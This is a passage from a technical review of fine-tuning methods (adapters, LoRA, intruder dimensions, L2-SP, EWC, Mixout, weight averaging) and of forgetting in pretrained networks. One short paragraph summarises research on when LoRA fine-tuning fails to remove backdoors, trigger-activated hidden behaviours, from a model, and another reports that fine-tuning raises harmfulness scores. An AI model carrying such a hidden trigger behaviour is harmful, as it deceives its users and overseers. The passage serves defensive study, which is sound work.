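The learning rate can explain such a gap. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 400 million weights to recognise unsafe prompts, using 15 seeds per method. At the usual learning rates, the standard deviation was 2.0 points for LoRA and 0.4 for full fine-tuning. When they chose both rates by the same search, LoRA's rate dropped to a quarter of its usual value, the standard deviation of its results fell to 0.65, and its average accuracy matched that of full fine-tuning.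 Too high a learning rate thus still makes results less stable, though none of these runs collapsed as BERT's had.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports the clearest recent collapse. With correct labels, Llama-2 scored between 94.0% and 94.5% at judging reviews, whatever the seed. When the researchers reversed 40% of the training labels, it scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2% with three different seeds. They suggest that this much noise puts training near a critical threshold, but they did not examine the gradients, so the cause may differ from the one in BERT.

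The seed can also affect how harmful a model is after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes five fine-tuned versions of each model for each dataset. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful on a standard safety test, but the scores varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Comparing methods using one run of each is therefore risky. Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation by Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) in which such comparisons produced a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones.

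## Can a frozen network learn new tasks through small added modules?

LoRA, which appeared in several of these recent results, belongs to a family of methods that freeze every pretrained weight and train a small module for each new task. Linear probing is the extreme case, since it adds only a task head. The other methods also change the activations passed between the frozen layers, so they can correct features that don't fully suit the new task. One large network can then serve many tasks, and because each task has its own module, learning a new task cannot reduce performance on earlier ones.

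### A new column for each task

An early version added a whole network per task. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, trained a network on one video game, froze it, and placed a new, randomly initialized network beside it for the next game. They call each network a column. Layer i of the new column computes

h_i = f(W_i h_{i−1} + Σ_j U_{ij} h⁽ʲ⁾_{i−1})

Here h_{i−1} holds the new column's activations one layer down, h⁽ʲ⁾_{i−1} holds those of frozen column j, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Only W and U change during training. The new column can use the old features, ignore them by setting U to zero, or learn new ones.

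Rusu and colleagues tested the method on altered versions of Pong, other Atari games and 3D mazes. They measured the average score over all of training, so fast learning counts as well as a good final result. In the table, 100 is the score of a network trained only on the new game.

| Method | Pong variants, median | Atari, median | Mazes, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, only the output layer trained | 7 | 21 | 85 |
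| Pretrained network, fully fine-tuned | 160 | 110 | 112 |
| New column beside a frozen random column | 131 | 95 | 108 |
| New column beside a frozen pretrained column | 169 | 112 | 115 |

The new column did slightly better than full fine-tuning in all three groups. On the Pong variants, however, a frozen random column gave nearly half the gain, so some of the benefit came from the architecture, not from learned features.

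Rusu and colleagues also measured how strongly the new column's decisions reacted to small changes in each column's activations. When the second game was a mirrored version of Pong, the network reused both convolutional layers and relearned the layer above them. When the picture was zoomed, it reused the first layer and learned a new second one. This is good evidence of reuse, because the new column could have learned its own filters. But reuse did not always help. On Atari, the networks with the worst transfer depended entirely on the old convolutional layers, while the best ones combined old features with new ones. They suggest that old features can lead training quickly to a mediocre solution.

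The number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) describes a version for robots with fewer weights. It reduces each link between layers of width d from d² weights to 2rd, where r is small, and adds a gate that can nearly close links to unrelated tasks.

### Residual adapters for images

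Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017), in *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters*, kept a single network and inserted small trainable layers into it. Each one computes

g(x) = x + α ∗ x

where x is the output of a frozen layer and α is a set of filters one pixel wide. Such a filter mixes the features found at one position and ignores neighbouring positions. A frozen filter covers three by three pixels, so it has nine times as many weights. Adapters for one task add about 11% to the network, and those for ten tasks roughly double it.

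To compare methods, Rebuffi and colleagues built the Visual Decathlon, ten image collections that include ImageNet, aircraft, flowers, handwritten characters, house numbers and pedestrians. A method earns

1,000 · (1 − E/E_max)²

points on each, where E is its error rate and E_max is twice the error rate of a fully fine-tuned network. It earns nothing if E exceeds E_max. Full fine-tuning therefore earns 250 points per task, or 2,500 in all.

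| Method | Total size, in networks | Mean accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 10 | 70.3 | 1,625 |
| Frozen network, new task heads | 1 | 54.3 | 544 |
| Full fine-tuning | 10 | 76.5 | 2,500 |
| Frozen network, new normalization weights | 1.01 | 71.8 | 1,363 |
| Residual adapters | 2 | 73.9 | 2,118 |
| Residual adapters, stronger weight decay where useful | 2 | 76.9 | 2,621 |

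Weight decay pulls α towards zero, where the adapter passes its input on unchanged, so stronger decay keeps the network closer to its ImageNet features. Stronger decay raised accuracy from 66.2% to 81.7% on the flowers collection, which has only about 2,000 images. Rebuffi and colleagues tuned the decay for each collection, and the fully fine-tuned networks might also have improved with such tuning.

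On images of house numbers, training only a task head on the frozen ImageNet network gave 43.5% accuracy. Adding small adapters raised this to 96.1%, close to the 96.6% from full fine-tuning. Linear probing alone would make the ImageNet features look nearly useless for recognizing digits.

*Efficient parametrization of multi-domain deep neural networks* (2018) reports that placing the adapters in parallel with the frozen filters instead of in series added a further one point of accuracy and 250 decathlon points.

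### Switching weights off

In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) learned which of a network's existing weights to switch off for each new task, and added no new layers except the task head. A filter with weights (0.1, 0.9, −0.5, 1) can become (0, 0.9, −0.5, 0), but no weight can change to any value other than 0. Training keeps a hidden number for every weight, and the weight stays on while that number is at least 0.005. A threshold has no useful gradient, so they computed the gradient for the on/off mask and applied it to the hidden numbers. After training, they stored only the mask. It takes one bit per weight instead of the usual 32, so each new task adds about 3% to the network's size.

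The table gives error rates for ResNet-50.

| Dataset | New task head only | Mask on ImageNet weights | Full fine-tuning | Mask on random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 30.0 | 18.4 | 17.2 | 66.2 |
| Cars | 47.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 77.8 |
| Flowers | 14.0 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 71.2 |
| Paintings, by artist | 44.4 | 28.7 | 24.4 | 64.7 |
| Sketches | 49.1 | 20.1 | 19.2 | 43.8 |

Masks came within about two percentage points of fine-tuning on every dataset except the paintings. On the paintings, retraining the normalization layers as well lowered the error to 25.9%. With the older VGG-16 network, masks did slightly better than fine-tuning on four of the five datasets.

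As the last column shows, a masked random network made fewer errors on sketches than a task head trained on ImageNet features. Choosing among millions of fixed weights is evidently enough to build some useful features even when the weights are random, so a good result with frozen weights is not by itself evidence of reuse. The large gap between the masked ImageNet and masked random networks is much better evidence.

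Mallya and colleagues found that masks switched off more weights in higher layers. For birds and flowers, the lowest layers hardly changed, which agrees with the layer-copying experiments of Yosinski and colleagues. In the decathlon, Piggyback scored 2,838 using 1.28 times the storage of a single network. Rebuffi and colleagues' best version at twice the storage scored 2,643, even though it also retrained the shared weights on all ten tasks. The scoring rule exaggerates this lead, because Piggyback's mean accuracy was lower, at 76.6% against 77.2%. Its higher accuracy on pedestrians, 97.0% against 93.3%, was worth about 340 points, more than its whole lead.

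### Bottleneck adapters for BERT

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, put two adapters in each of BERT's layers, one after attention and one after the small feed-forward network. In the smaller BERT, each adapter receives a vector h of 768 numbers and processes it in four steps:

1. It multiplies h by a matrix W_down, which shrinks it to m numbers, such as 64.
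2. It applies a nonlinear function φ.
3. It multiplies the result by a matrix W_up, which expands it back to 768 numbers.
4. It adds the original h.

In one formula, with b and c as constant vectors,

adapter(h) = h + W_up φ(W_down h + b) + c

For example, an adapter with a bottleneck of one might receive the vector (2, −1, 3). If W_down is (1, 0, 1), the first step gives 5, which φ leaves unchanged because it is positive. If W_up is (0, 0.2, −0.1), the correction is (0, 1, −0.5), and adding this to the input gives (2, 0, 2.5). This adapter can only move vectors along the direction (0, 0.2, −0.1), by an amount that depends on the input. With m = 64, an adapter can combine 64 such directions.

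One adapter has 2md + d + m weights, where d is the length of h. For the smaller BERT this gives:

| Part | Trainable weights |
|---|---|
| W_down and W_up, 64 × 768 each | 98,304 |
| b and c | 832 |
| One adapter | 99,136 |
| 24 adapters, two in each of 12 layers | 2,379,264 |
| Normalization layers | About 40,000 |
| Task head for two labels | 1,536 |

The total is about 2.4 million, or 2.2% of BERT's 110 million weights.

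Training starts with adapter weights close to zero, so each adapter initially passes on almost exactly what it receives, and the network behaves like pretrained BERT. Large random starting weights would add noise at 24 points, and the frozen layers above could not adjust to it. Houlsby and colleagues tested starting weights with standard deviations from 0.0000001 to 1. Any standard deviation below 0.01 worked, and larger ones lowered accuracy, especially on judging grammaticality.

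On GLUE with the larger BERT, adapters scored 80.0 and full fine-tuning 80.4. Houlsby and colleagues chose the best bottleneck size m for each task, and the adapters averaged 3.6% of the network's size. The largest drop was on MNLI, from 86.7 with full fine-tuning to 84.9 with adapters, while RTE rose from 70.1 to 71.5. With m fixed at 64, the overall score was 79.6. They ran each setting from five seeds and kept the run that did best on held-out data, so small differences on the small datasets mean little. On 17 other text datasets, using the smaller BERT, adapters averaged 73.3 and full fine-tuning 73.7.

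Spreading the trainable weights across the layers mattered more than how many there were. On MNLI, fine-tuning only BERT's top layer, with about 9 million weights, gave 77.8% accuracy. Adapters spread across the layers, with about 2 million weights, gave 83.7%, and full fine-tuning gave 84.4%.

Removing the trained adapters from any one layer lowered performance by at most 2%, but removing them all left the network giving the most common answer. That task head therefore needed the adapters to correct the frozen features. Removing the adapters from the lowest five layers hardly affected MNLI, which fits Merchant and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on MNLI mainly changes the top layers of BERT.

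Later methods add even fewer weights. *AdapterBias* (2022) reports an average GLUE score of 81.2 with 0.17 million added weights per task, against 81.1 for Houlsby's adapters with 7.14 million. These averages use a different formula from the 80.0 and 80.4 above.

### A few hundred random directions

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how few numbers could steer a pretrained network to a new task. They used a method that Chunyuan Li and colleagues had proposed in 2018. Let θ₀ be the list of all D pretrained weights. Instead of training them freely, one trains a short list z of d numbers and sets

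θ = θ₀ + Mz

where M is a random matrix, fixed in advance, that turns d numbers into D. Suppose the pretrained weights are (0.9, −0.4, 0.2), d is 1, and M is the random direction (1, −1, 2). Training z to 0.1 gives (1.0, −0.5, 0.4). For a network the size of the larger RoBERTa and d = 1,000, an ordinary M would need 1.42 terabytes of memory, so Aghajanyan and colleagues used a structured random matrix that a computer can multiply without storing it. They also let training scale the update separately in each layer.

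The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning.

| Network | Paraphrases (MRPC) | Quora question pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT, larger | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 207 | 774 |

The figure of 207 includes the task head, which alone would normally have at least 2,048 weights in a network of this size. Larger networks generally needed fewer dimensions. When Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained the smaller RoBERTa themselves, the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell steadily during pretraining.

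The 90% criterion is loose, however. If full fine-tuning reaches 88% on MRPC, the target is 79%, and always giving the most common answer scores about 68%. The method also changes every weight in the network and fixes only the directions in which the weights can move, so the features may change even when few numbers are trained. Aghajanyan and colleagues note that nobody had shown that ordinary gradient descent moves within such a small set of directions.

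### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The idea that a small update is enough led Hu and colleagues to propose LoRA (low-rank adaptation) in 2021. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B is an m × r matrix, A is an r × n matrix, r is the rank, and the constant α sets the strength of the update. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 weights instead of 16.8 million. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the network again begins exactly as pretrained.

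LoRA often matches full fine-tuning while keeping the pretrained weights frozen, so the old features, with a small correction, can be enough for the new task. Full fine-tuning could still reach the same accuracy by changing the network in other ways, so one has to compare the two solutions directly to tell whether they reuse the same features.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the weight matrices produced by the two methods in RoBERTa and in Llama models with 7 billion weights. The paper used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of parts, each mapping one input direction to one output direction with a strength called its singular value. In fully fine-tuned matrices, the strongest parts nearly matched pretrained ones. LoRA matrices often had strong parts whose output directions had low cosine similarity to every pretrained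 output direction. The paper calls these parts intruder dimensions.

A new direction can still be one the old matrix could produce. For example, an equal mix of all 4,096 pretrained directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with each of them.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16 and in Llama 2 at ranks up to at least 256. Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics had none at rank 2,048, which suggests that low rank causes them. But when the researchers kept α at 8 instead of raising it with the rank, intruder dimensions appeared at every rank.

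They then tested how much each model forgot of its pretraining. LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both did equally well on the new task. But at high learning rates, LoRA developed many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning did. To test whether the intruders were the cause, they scaled down the strongest one in each matrix after training. In Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, cutting it to 30% of its strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

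This is good evidence that intruders cause forgetting within LoRA models. But they cannot explain why full fine-tuning usually causes more forgetting than LoRA, because full fine-tuning creates hardly any intruders. A fully fine-tuned matrix can keep the overall structure of the pretrained one and still disrupt more of the network's earlier abilities.

Freezing the weights preserves old abilities only while the update is kept separate. Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning. They recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task.

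### Disputes over intruder dimensions

*VeFA* (2025) objects to the use of cosine similarity because reordering a network's units changes the directions in its weight matrices without changing what it computes. Cosine similarity can therefore show a difference that doesn't matter. *VeFA* proposes a definition based on the space that the directions span. The objection is correct in general but probably matters little here, because fine-tuned copies of one network usually keep their units in the same order.

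Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derive how strong an update must be to create an intruder. For a square matrix with p singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the threshold is

θ̄ = 1/φ, where φ = (1/p) Σᵢ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and z is a value just above the largest singular value. If z is 1 and almost all the singular values are near zero, θ̄ is about 1, so the update must be as strong as the strongest pretrained part. If they are all 0.9, θ̄ is 0.19, and a much weaker update stands out. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over many directions, and none of them comes near the threshold.

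Across 18 LoRA updates, the formula predicted the threshold within a factor of two in 82% of layers. Assigning every layer the median threshold measured for its update did equally well, but the formula needs no such measurement and can tell layers apart. Given one layer with intruders and one without, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average.

At rank 256, intruders appeared in none of OLMo-2's layers, 8% to 17% of Qwen's and Llama's, and 91% of Mistral's. Whether LoRA changes a network differently from full fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on the network. When Xie and Alanwar doubled the strength of Mistral's update, its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts words, rose from 9.7 to 9,092. A rank-16 update to OLMo-2 at four times its normal strength raised perplexity only to 7.5.

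An update can also be too weak. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) analyses when LoRA training on clean data removes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. In its analysis, the update must be strong enough relative to the pretrained weights, and its main directions must match the ordinary task more closely than they match the trigger. Otherwise the frozen weights continue to produce the hidden behaviour. Strengthening the update to override them also moves it closer to the strength at which intruders appear.

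## Does keeping weights near their pretrained values limit forgetting?

Adapters and LoRA protect old abilities by freezing every pretrained weight. A less strict approach lets all the weights change but adds a loss penalty that grows as they move away from their pretrained values.

Fine-tuning often includes a penalty already. Weight decay adds (α/2) Σᵢ wᵢ² to the loss, which pulls every weight wᵢ towards zero with a strength α. That makes sense when training starts from small random weights, but in fine-tuning it pulls the network away from what pretraining found. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, moved the target of the pull:

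L_new(w) + (α/2) Σᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, and wᵢ⁰ is the pretrained value of weight i. This penalty is called L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". The task head has no pretrained values, so it keeps ordinary weight decay.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is an older method from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. It multiplies each squared distance by an estimate Fᵢ of how much the old task depends on that weight:

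L_new(w) + (α/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

Fᵢ, the Fisher information, is the squared gradient of the log probability of the network's answer with respect to weight i, averaged over the old task's data. It is large when a small change in the weight would change the answers a lot. EWC's formula comes from Bayes' rule. What the old data imply about the weights becomes the prior for the new task, and EWC approximates that prior with a separate normal distribution for each weight, centred on its old value and narrow where Fᵢ is large.

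Suppose a weight was 0.9 after pretraining and fine-tuning has moved it to 1.0. The gradient of the new task's loss is −0.2, so a slightly larger weight would lower that loss. The learning rate is 0.1 and α is 1.

| Method | Gradient from the penalty | Total gradient | Weight after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | −0.2 | 1.020 |
| Weight decay | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.920 |
| L2-SP | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.010 |
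| EWC, important weight (F = 5) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.970 |
| EWC, unimportant weight (F = 0.1) | 0.01 | −0.19 | 1.019 |

Weight decay pulls weights toward zero, so it can outweigh the new task's gradient even when a weight has barely moved from its pretrained value. L2-SP pulls toward the pretrained value instead, so it only slows the weight's movement at that point. EWC pulls the weight back if it is important to the old task.

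The difference grows over a whole run. If the new task alone would move the weight to w* and its loss has curvature c there, L2-SP ends at

(c·w* + α·w⁰) / (c + α)

Weight decay gives the same formula with zero in place of w⁰. With w* = 2, w⁰ = 0.9 and α = 1, L2-SP ends at 1.90 and weight decay at 1.82 when the new task depends strongly on the weight (c = 10). When the task hardly depends on it (c = 0.1), L2-SP ends at 1.00 and weight decay at 0.18. Weight decay therefore shrinks weights that matter little to the new task close to zero, even if other tasks depend on them.

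Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights would also fix the worked example of feature distortion, where fine-tuning raised the feature's weight on the familiar direction from 1 to 1.272 and left the task head too small. With L2-SP on the features and no decay on the task head, the total loss is zero only when that weight and the task head both equal 1, which is the linear probing solution. Real features are imperfect, however, and Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT did better than explicit regularization on Living-17. They report this in a footnote that does not name the penalty, and they call for a fuller study.

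### Results on image tasks

Li and colleagues fine-tuned ResNets pretrained on ImageNet or, for indoor scene recognition, on Places 365, a collection of scene photographs. They chose the strength of each penalty by cross-validation and averaged results over five runs. They also reattached the original output layer to each fine-tuned network and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the network had lost on its pretraining task.

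| New task | Weight decay | L2-SP | L2-SP with Fisher weights | Old task lost, weight decay | Old task lost, L2-SP | Old task lost, Fisher weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Caltech-256, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Caltech-256, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

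L2-SP raised accuracy on the new task by 1.1 to 4.6 points and reduced the accuracy lost on the old task by roughly two thirds or more. The baseline was weight decay rather than fine-tuning with no penalty, so some of these gains may come from removing a harmful pull towards zero. On Caltech-256, the accuracy gain was larger with fewer training images.

Testing with the old output layer can exaggerate forgetting, since the test fails even if fine-tuning merely rotates the features. But a second measurement gave a similar result. For each unit, Li and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in its new activations was explained by its old activations. After fine-tuning with L2-SP, this share was close to 1 in the first layers and still about 0.6 at the top. After fine-tuning with weight decay, some units had changed considerably even in the first layers, and the share was low at the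 top.

Freezing the first layers also improved fine-tuning with weight decay, but no number of frozen layers made it as good as L2-SP. A variant of the penalty that encourages some weights to stay exactly at their pretrained values did worse than L2-SP, and Li and colleagues attribute this to difficulties with optimization.

### When the importance of each weight matters

The Fisher weights did not improve accuracy on the new task and preserved only about half a point on the old one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found them essential. They trained a network on handwritten digits, then on the same digits with the pixels shuffled in a fixed order, then on another shuffle. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A uniform penalty reduced the forgetting but prevented the network from learning the new task properly, whereas EWC, which uses the Fisher weights, reduced the forgetting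 and still let the network learn the new task.

The difference between the tasks probably explains the disagreement. Shuffling pixels makes the old first-layer features nearly useless, so many weights have to change a lot, and the method has to distinguish those that can change without harming the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that, after a large shuffle, the two tasks depended on different weights in the early layers but shared weights near the output. Classifying dog photographs requires much the same early features as classifying the rest of ImageNet, so pulling all weights equally toward their pretrained values does little harm.

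They also trained networks on ten Atari games in sequence, counting one point for each game played at human level or better. The total stayed below 1 without EWC. Networks trained with EWC learned several games but scored lower than ten separate networks would have. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments, adding rotated digits, and again found that EWC reduced forgetting considerably but made the networks slightly worse at learning the new tasks.

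### Mixout

Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, keep BERT near its pretrained weights by a random method. Where dropout switches off randomly chosen units at a training step, Mixout gives the weights leaving those units their pretrained values for that step. With probability p a weight takes the value w⁰, and otherwise it takes

w⁰ + (w − w⁰)/(1 − p)

so that its average is still w. With w⁰ = 0.9, w = 1.0 and p = 0.7, the network uses 0.9 on 70% of steps and 1.23 on the rest. The further w has moved from w⁰, the more the weight jumps around, and the loss usually suffers. For a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola, Lee and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least

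L(w) + (m/2) · p/(1 − p) · ‖w − w⁰‖²

where m measures the curvature. Mixout therefore resembles L2-SP with a strength that depends on the local shape of the loss. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the proof is only a guide.

They fine-tuned the larger BERT from 20 random starts per task. The table gives the average score, with the best run in brackets.

| Task | Standard recipe | Penalty towards pretrained weights | Mixout, p = 0.8 |
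|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 56.5 (73.6) | 56.3 (71.5) | 64.0 (74.0) |
| MRPC | 83.4 (90.4) | 86.2 (91.6) | 89.0 (90.7) |
| CoLA | 38.8 (63.3) | 41.9 (65.6) | 57.9 (63.8) |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 82.4 (90.3) | 85.4 (90.5) | 89.4 (90.3) |

Mixout raised average scores by 5.6 to 19.1 points, mainly by preventing failed runs, but raised the best scores by at most half a point. On CoLA, seven of the 20 standard runs failed, compared with one Mixout run with p set to 0.7. On movie reviews, which have far more training data, Mixout scored 93.5 and the standard recipe 93.4.

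This is weak evidence that Mixout works by preserving knowledge. Mosbach and colleagues later traced such failures to optimization, and their corrected recipe averaged 67.3 on RTE without keeping the weights near their pretrained values.

### Recall and Learn

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, let the penalty fade during training. They begin with EWC, but its importance estimates require the pretraining data, which are often unavailable or too large to use. They therefore treat all weights as equally important, which gives the L2-SP penalty again, and minimise

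s(t) · L_new + (1 − s(t)) · (γ/2) Σᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

where s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) rises from near 0 to near 1 as the step number t increases. With k = 0.1 and t₀ = 250, the new task has 0.7% of the total weight at step 200 and 99.3% at step 300. After that, training is almost ordinary fine-tuning.

They also modified Adam to apply the pull toward the pretrained weights separately from the loss, at the same rate for every weight. If the penalty were inside the loss, Adam's scaling would make the pull weakest on the weights with the largest gradients.

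On eight GLUE tasks, the 12-layer BERT averaged 84.3 with this method and 83.2 with ordinary fine-tuning, taking the median of five runs per task. The gain was 1.7 points on the four tasks with fewer than 10,000 examples and 0.4 on the larger ones. Chen and colleagues picked the best k and t₀ from 20 combinations and reported scores on development data, which may favour their method.

Training can even start from random weights, because the early pull carries the network back towards the pretrained values. The random start gave an average of 78.7 on the four small tasks, compared with 78.3 from pretrained weights and 77.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. One suggested explanation is that a random start lets the network search more widely, but a gap of 0.4 points between medians of five runs is too small to need an explanation.

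### Averaging the weights after training

One can also fine-tune without a penalty, then move the weights part of the way back toward their pretrained values. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, average the pretrained and fine-tuned weights and recommend an equal mix. This requires a pretrained network that can already do the task, so they used CLIP with a task head built from its text network. The table shows accuracy for a large CLIP vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet.

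| Test set | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual scenes) | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Mean of the five unfamiliar sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points but lowered it on unfamiliar data by 4.8. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights produced a network that beat both on all six test sets. The averaged network also beat the fine-tuned one on six other distribution shifts, by 1.7 to 23.2 points. These included satellite and wildlife images, on which the pretrained network scored below 30%.

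Averaging two sets of weights works only if the loss stays low along the line between them. Neyshabur and colleagues had found that it does for two fine-tuned copies of one network, and Wortsman and colleagues found something similar for a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. Their averaged network scored 86.8 on ImageNet, compared with a mean of 81.4 for the pretrained and fine-tuned networks' separate scores.

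A shared loss basin explains why averaging does no harm, but not why it helps. Wortsman and colleagues studied the simpler case where only the task head changes, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two networks' outputs. The fine-tuned classifier was more confident on ImageNet, and the pretrained one on unfamiliar data. When they disagreed, the more confident classifier tended to determine the averaged prediction, and it was usually better suited to the data.

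Wortsman and colleagues also tried the L2-SP penalty on a smaller CLIP network. None of the penalty strengths, learning rates or training lengths they tried matched the best weight averages. They cite Andreassen and colleagues, who found that many methods from continual learning, the field that produced EWC, could not preserve accuracy across several natural shifts. Penalties have improved accuracy on small new datasets and reduced forgetting of the old task, but the evidence that they protect accuracy on unfamiliar data is much weaker.

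*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies averaging to Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion weights, after fine-tuning on reasoning problems. Further fine-tuning tends to make a model's single attempts more accurate but its repeated attempts less varied. The averaged model combined the accuracy of a late stage of training with the variety of an early one, and was more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in several tries. It also learned faster when later trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

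### Distance between weights and changes in behaviour

Chen and colleagues measured forgetting only as the straight-line distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights. They did not test whether BERT could still predict hidden words. Distance does not capture the direction of a change in the weights, which can matter far more than its size.

Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 768 activations, each +1 or −1, and fine-tuning raises or lowers each weight by 0.01. The weights move a Euclidean distance of 0.28 whatever the signs of the changes. If the signs are random, the unit's output typically shifts by about 0.28. If each change has the same sign as its activation, the output shifts by 7.68. Gradient descent tends to produce the second kind of change, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies.

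An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows the same problem in a real network. They pretrained a small network on one collection of handwritten digits, on which it reached 99.2% accuracy, and then fine-tuned it on another with Mixout. Raising p kept the weights closer to their pretrained values, but accuracy on the old digits fell to about 72% for every value of p tested. Accuracy fell even further with dropout, so pulling the weights toward their pretrained values helped somewhat, but keeping them closer did not reduce forgetting further.

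Weighting the distance by importance helps only to the extent that the importance estimates are accurate. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) bases these estimates on Fisher information. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested them by adding noise to the weights of a network that played the Atari game Breakout. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher information did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were informative. But noise confined to weights that the estimates rated as having no importance did as much damage as noise concentrated on the low-Fisher weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues conclude that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

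The results on photographs are better evidence for penalties because Li and colleagues checked activations and old-task accuracy as well as weights.

An alternative is to penalise changes in what the network does. In replay, engineers mix examples from the old task into the new training data, so the weights can change freely as long as the old answers stay correct. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for long sequences of tasks because the stored data would grow with every task. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model can generate text resembling its own pretraining data. It reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduced forgetting, both in models straight from pretraining and in models already trained to follow instructions. It also says that a small model pretrained on a very large dataset may have no spare capacity to learn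 something new without overwriting something old.

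## Do large language models change in the places earlier work predicted?

Studies of image networks and BERT suggest three things to expect when fine-tuning larger language models. Fine-tuning should mostly change the upper layers, where Merchant and colleagues found the largest changes in BERT's activations. It should need to alter only a small part of the network, since training small adapters or training along a few hundred random directions was often enough. And fine-tuning with a new, randomly initialized task head should distort pretrained features.

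### Layers that change and layers that matter

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million weights to Llama-2-7B with 7 billion. They used two datasets each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. In every model and on every task, CKA between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. This agrees with the results on BERT.

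Attention patterns changed much less in Llama-2-7B than in Llama-3.2-1B. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models have richer features to reuse, but Llama-2-7B was also trained for fewer epochs on five of the six datasets.

They then looked for the parts of each fine-tuned model that its task depends on. Their method, edge attribution patching, treats the network as a graph. The nodes are mainly attention heads and feed-forward networks, and each edge carries the output of one node into a later one. Every test input has a corrupted copy that lacks the information needed for the answer, such as a film review with the word "tedious" blanked out. The score of the edge from node u to node v is

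S = | E[ ∇L · Δa ] |

L is the model's margin for the correct answer over the best wrong one, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to v's input. Δa is the change in that input when u receives the corrupted text, and E is the average over examples. Suppose corruption lowers one number in v's input from 3 to 1, and each unit of that number adds 0.5 to the margin. The edge then scores 1, because corrupting it should lower the margin by about 1. Scoring every edge this way takes only a few passes through the network, while testing them separately would take one run per edge.

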